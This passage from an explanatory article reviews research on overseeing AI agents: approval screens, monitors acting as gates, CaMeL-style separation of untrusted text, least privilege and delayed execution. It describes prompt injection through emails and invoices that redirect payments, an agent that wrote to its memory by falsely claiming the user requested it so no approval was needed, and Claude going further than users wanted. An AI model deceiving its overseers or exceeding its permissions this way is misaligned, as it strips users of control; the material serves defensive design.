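The researchers compared four screens, with 20 volunteers using each. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests:

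| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| CCL, with the same facts reorganised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganising it may also have helped. After adjustment, CCL's rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than the log's, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so there may have been no benefit. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people made seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with each screen. The researchers caution that real reviewers would see far fewer unsafe requests, and that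 nobody has yet tested what happens when CCL's summary is wrong.

The same monitor can act as an automatic gate, blocking both violations and unknown cases without asking anyone. The researchers tested it with two small language models, in 120 attack runs for each:

| | Unsafe actions that ran, without and with the gate | Harmless tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 43.3% and 5.0% | 104 and 100 of 120 |
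| Second model | 48.3% and 5.8% | 110 and 106 of 120 |

The run without a gate approved everything, so these figures don't compare the monitor with a human reviewer. They suggest that software can handle many of these cases alone when it has a complete record. When the record had gaps, the gate let the first model complete only 76.7% of harmless tasks. The researchers propose sending the unknown cases to a person, with a note of what is missing. People would then review only the emails that the software can't decide on.

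### Actions that never reach the person

Approval offers no protection if the policy lets the action run without it. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, an agent wrote to its own memory after claiming that the user had requested it. Because of that claim, the policy did not require approval, and the write succeeded under every design. The runtime should check such claims against its own records.

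Fewer questions may therefore mean less fatigue but more unreviewed actions. The researchers simulated this trade-off with approvers who became more likely to approve as a session went on:

| Actions that needed approval | Sessions in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| All | 35% |
| Only those involving amounts or new payees | 31% |

Of the 31%, 25 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval under the narrower policy. The ranking also changed when the researchers assumed more or less fatigue, so the table doesn't identify a best policy. But it shows why a developer who removes an approval request needs to limit the action in some other way.

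### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

In the opening example, a stranger's email determined both the recipient and the amount. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions in the first place. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it divides the work between two models. The first sees the user's request but none of the material the agent reads, and writes a short program. For "pay vendor-17's invoice", a simplified version might be:

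```python
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
amount = extract("total due", invoice)
transfer(amount=amount, recipient="vendor-17")
```

The second model performs the `extract` step. It reads the invoice but can't call any tools. Hidden text in the invoice can't add a second transfer or change the recipient, because the program already specifies one transfer and its recipient.

It can still change the amount. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). Ordinary code checks these labels before each tool call. A company could require that recipients come from the user or the payee list, and that a person approve any amount taken from a document. The card could then name the invoice as the source of the amount, so the approver knows what to check.

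This gives a stronger guarantee than asking a model to ignore suspicious text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes such labels mathematically. In its model, changing untrusted data can't affect any value that passes a test for being trusted. The guarantee holds only if the system labels its inputs correctly and keeps the labels as data moves.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that labels can get lost when one agent passes work to another. If the first agent puts text from a database into its instructions to the second, the second treats all of it as a trusted request. Their successor to CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. In tests with five language models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and none with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

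*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that this separation doesn't suit tasks in which the untrusted material specifies the steps. If a user tells the agent to do whatever an email asks, the first model can't plan the steps because it isn't allowed to read the email.

Text can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) say in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that CaMeL doesn't stop biased material from distorting a model's judgement. If a supplier's brochure persuades an agent that a poor product is the best one, the agent may buy it while following a legitimate plan. CaMeL also depends on the tools being trustworthy.

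### Least privilege, undo and delay

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Qu and colleagues describe Progent, a system that enforces written rules about which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. Such rules work even if the model has followed a hidden instruction, but they block only what their author thought to prohibit. In the payment example, the company could give the agent an account that holds 500 and can pay only existing vendors. The attack would then fail even if a tired employee approved it.

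People seem willing to let agents ask fewer questions if the agents have limits of this kind. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, developers asked for actions that are limited, visible or reversible in more than half of the responses.

Some actions don't need approval because a person can undo them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, in this mode, Claude Code edits files inside a project without asking its automated reviewer because the developer can review the changes through version control. This safeguard requires that the agent be unable to delete the version history. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts show whether a person could recover from an action and require extra confirmation if recovery would be difficult.

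Many actions can't be fully undone. A company can ask an auditor to delete a confidential file, but it can't make the auditor forget the contents. For these actions, a delay between approval and execution gives people time to reconsider. If the company holds payments to new recipients until the next morning, an accountant can review the day's list and may notice four payments of 600 that looked harmless individually. More can change during a longer wait, so the executor should recheck the payment's effect before it pays.

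### How much to rely on approval

The argument that developers overuse approval is mainly that people review actions poorly and that requests interrupt them. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers usually approved. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six, so adding their review would have helped very little. Frequent approval requests may also give a company false confidence, since the log will contain a genuine approval for every harmful action.

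Having people write their own rules didn't solve the problem in Yan's study. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the requests that went beyond their task. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of those actions than the people who had to decide on everything. The comparison is weaker because some of the group joined after random assignment had ended. Still, the result gives little reason to think that people protect themselves better by choosing to be asked.

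The case for keeping human approval is that software can't answer some questions from the data it has. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, which the user could have quickly corrected. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

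An automated reviewer also takes some control away from the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer automated review as the only alternative to constant prompts, although users may have little or no say in how the reviewer decides. Fixed limits avoid this because a person can read and change them.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different actions. The fortieth test run in a day doesn't need a person's decision if the agent works in an environment where it can do little damage. A first payment to an unfamiliar account does need one, because it is rare, hard to reverse and easy for an employee to check with the supplier. The high rejection rate for plans also suggests that people engage more when a question covers a meaningful choice. A developer could therefore ask once for approval of a whole batch of payments, with every recipient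 and the total on the card, and let the executor enforce that list.
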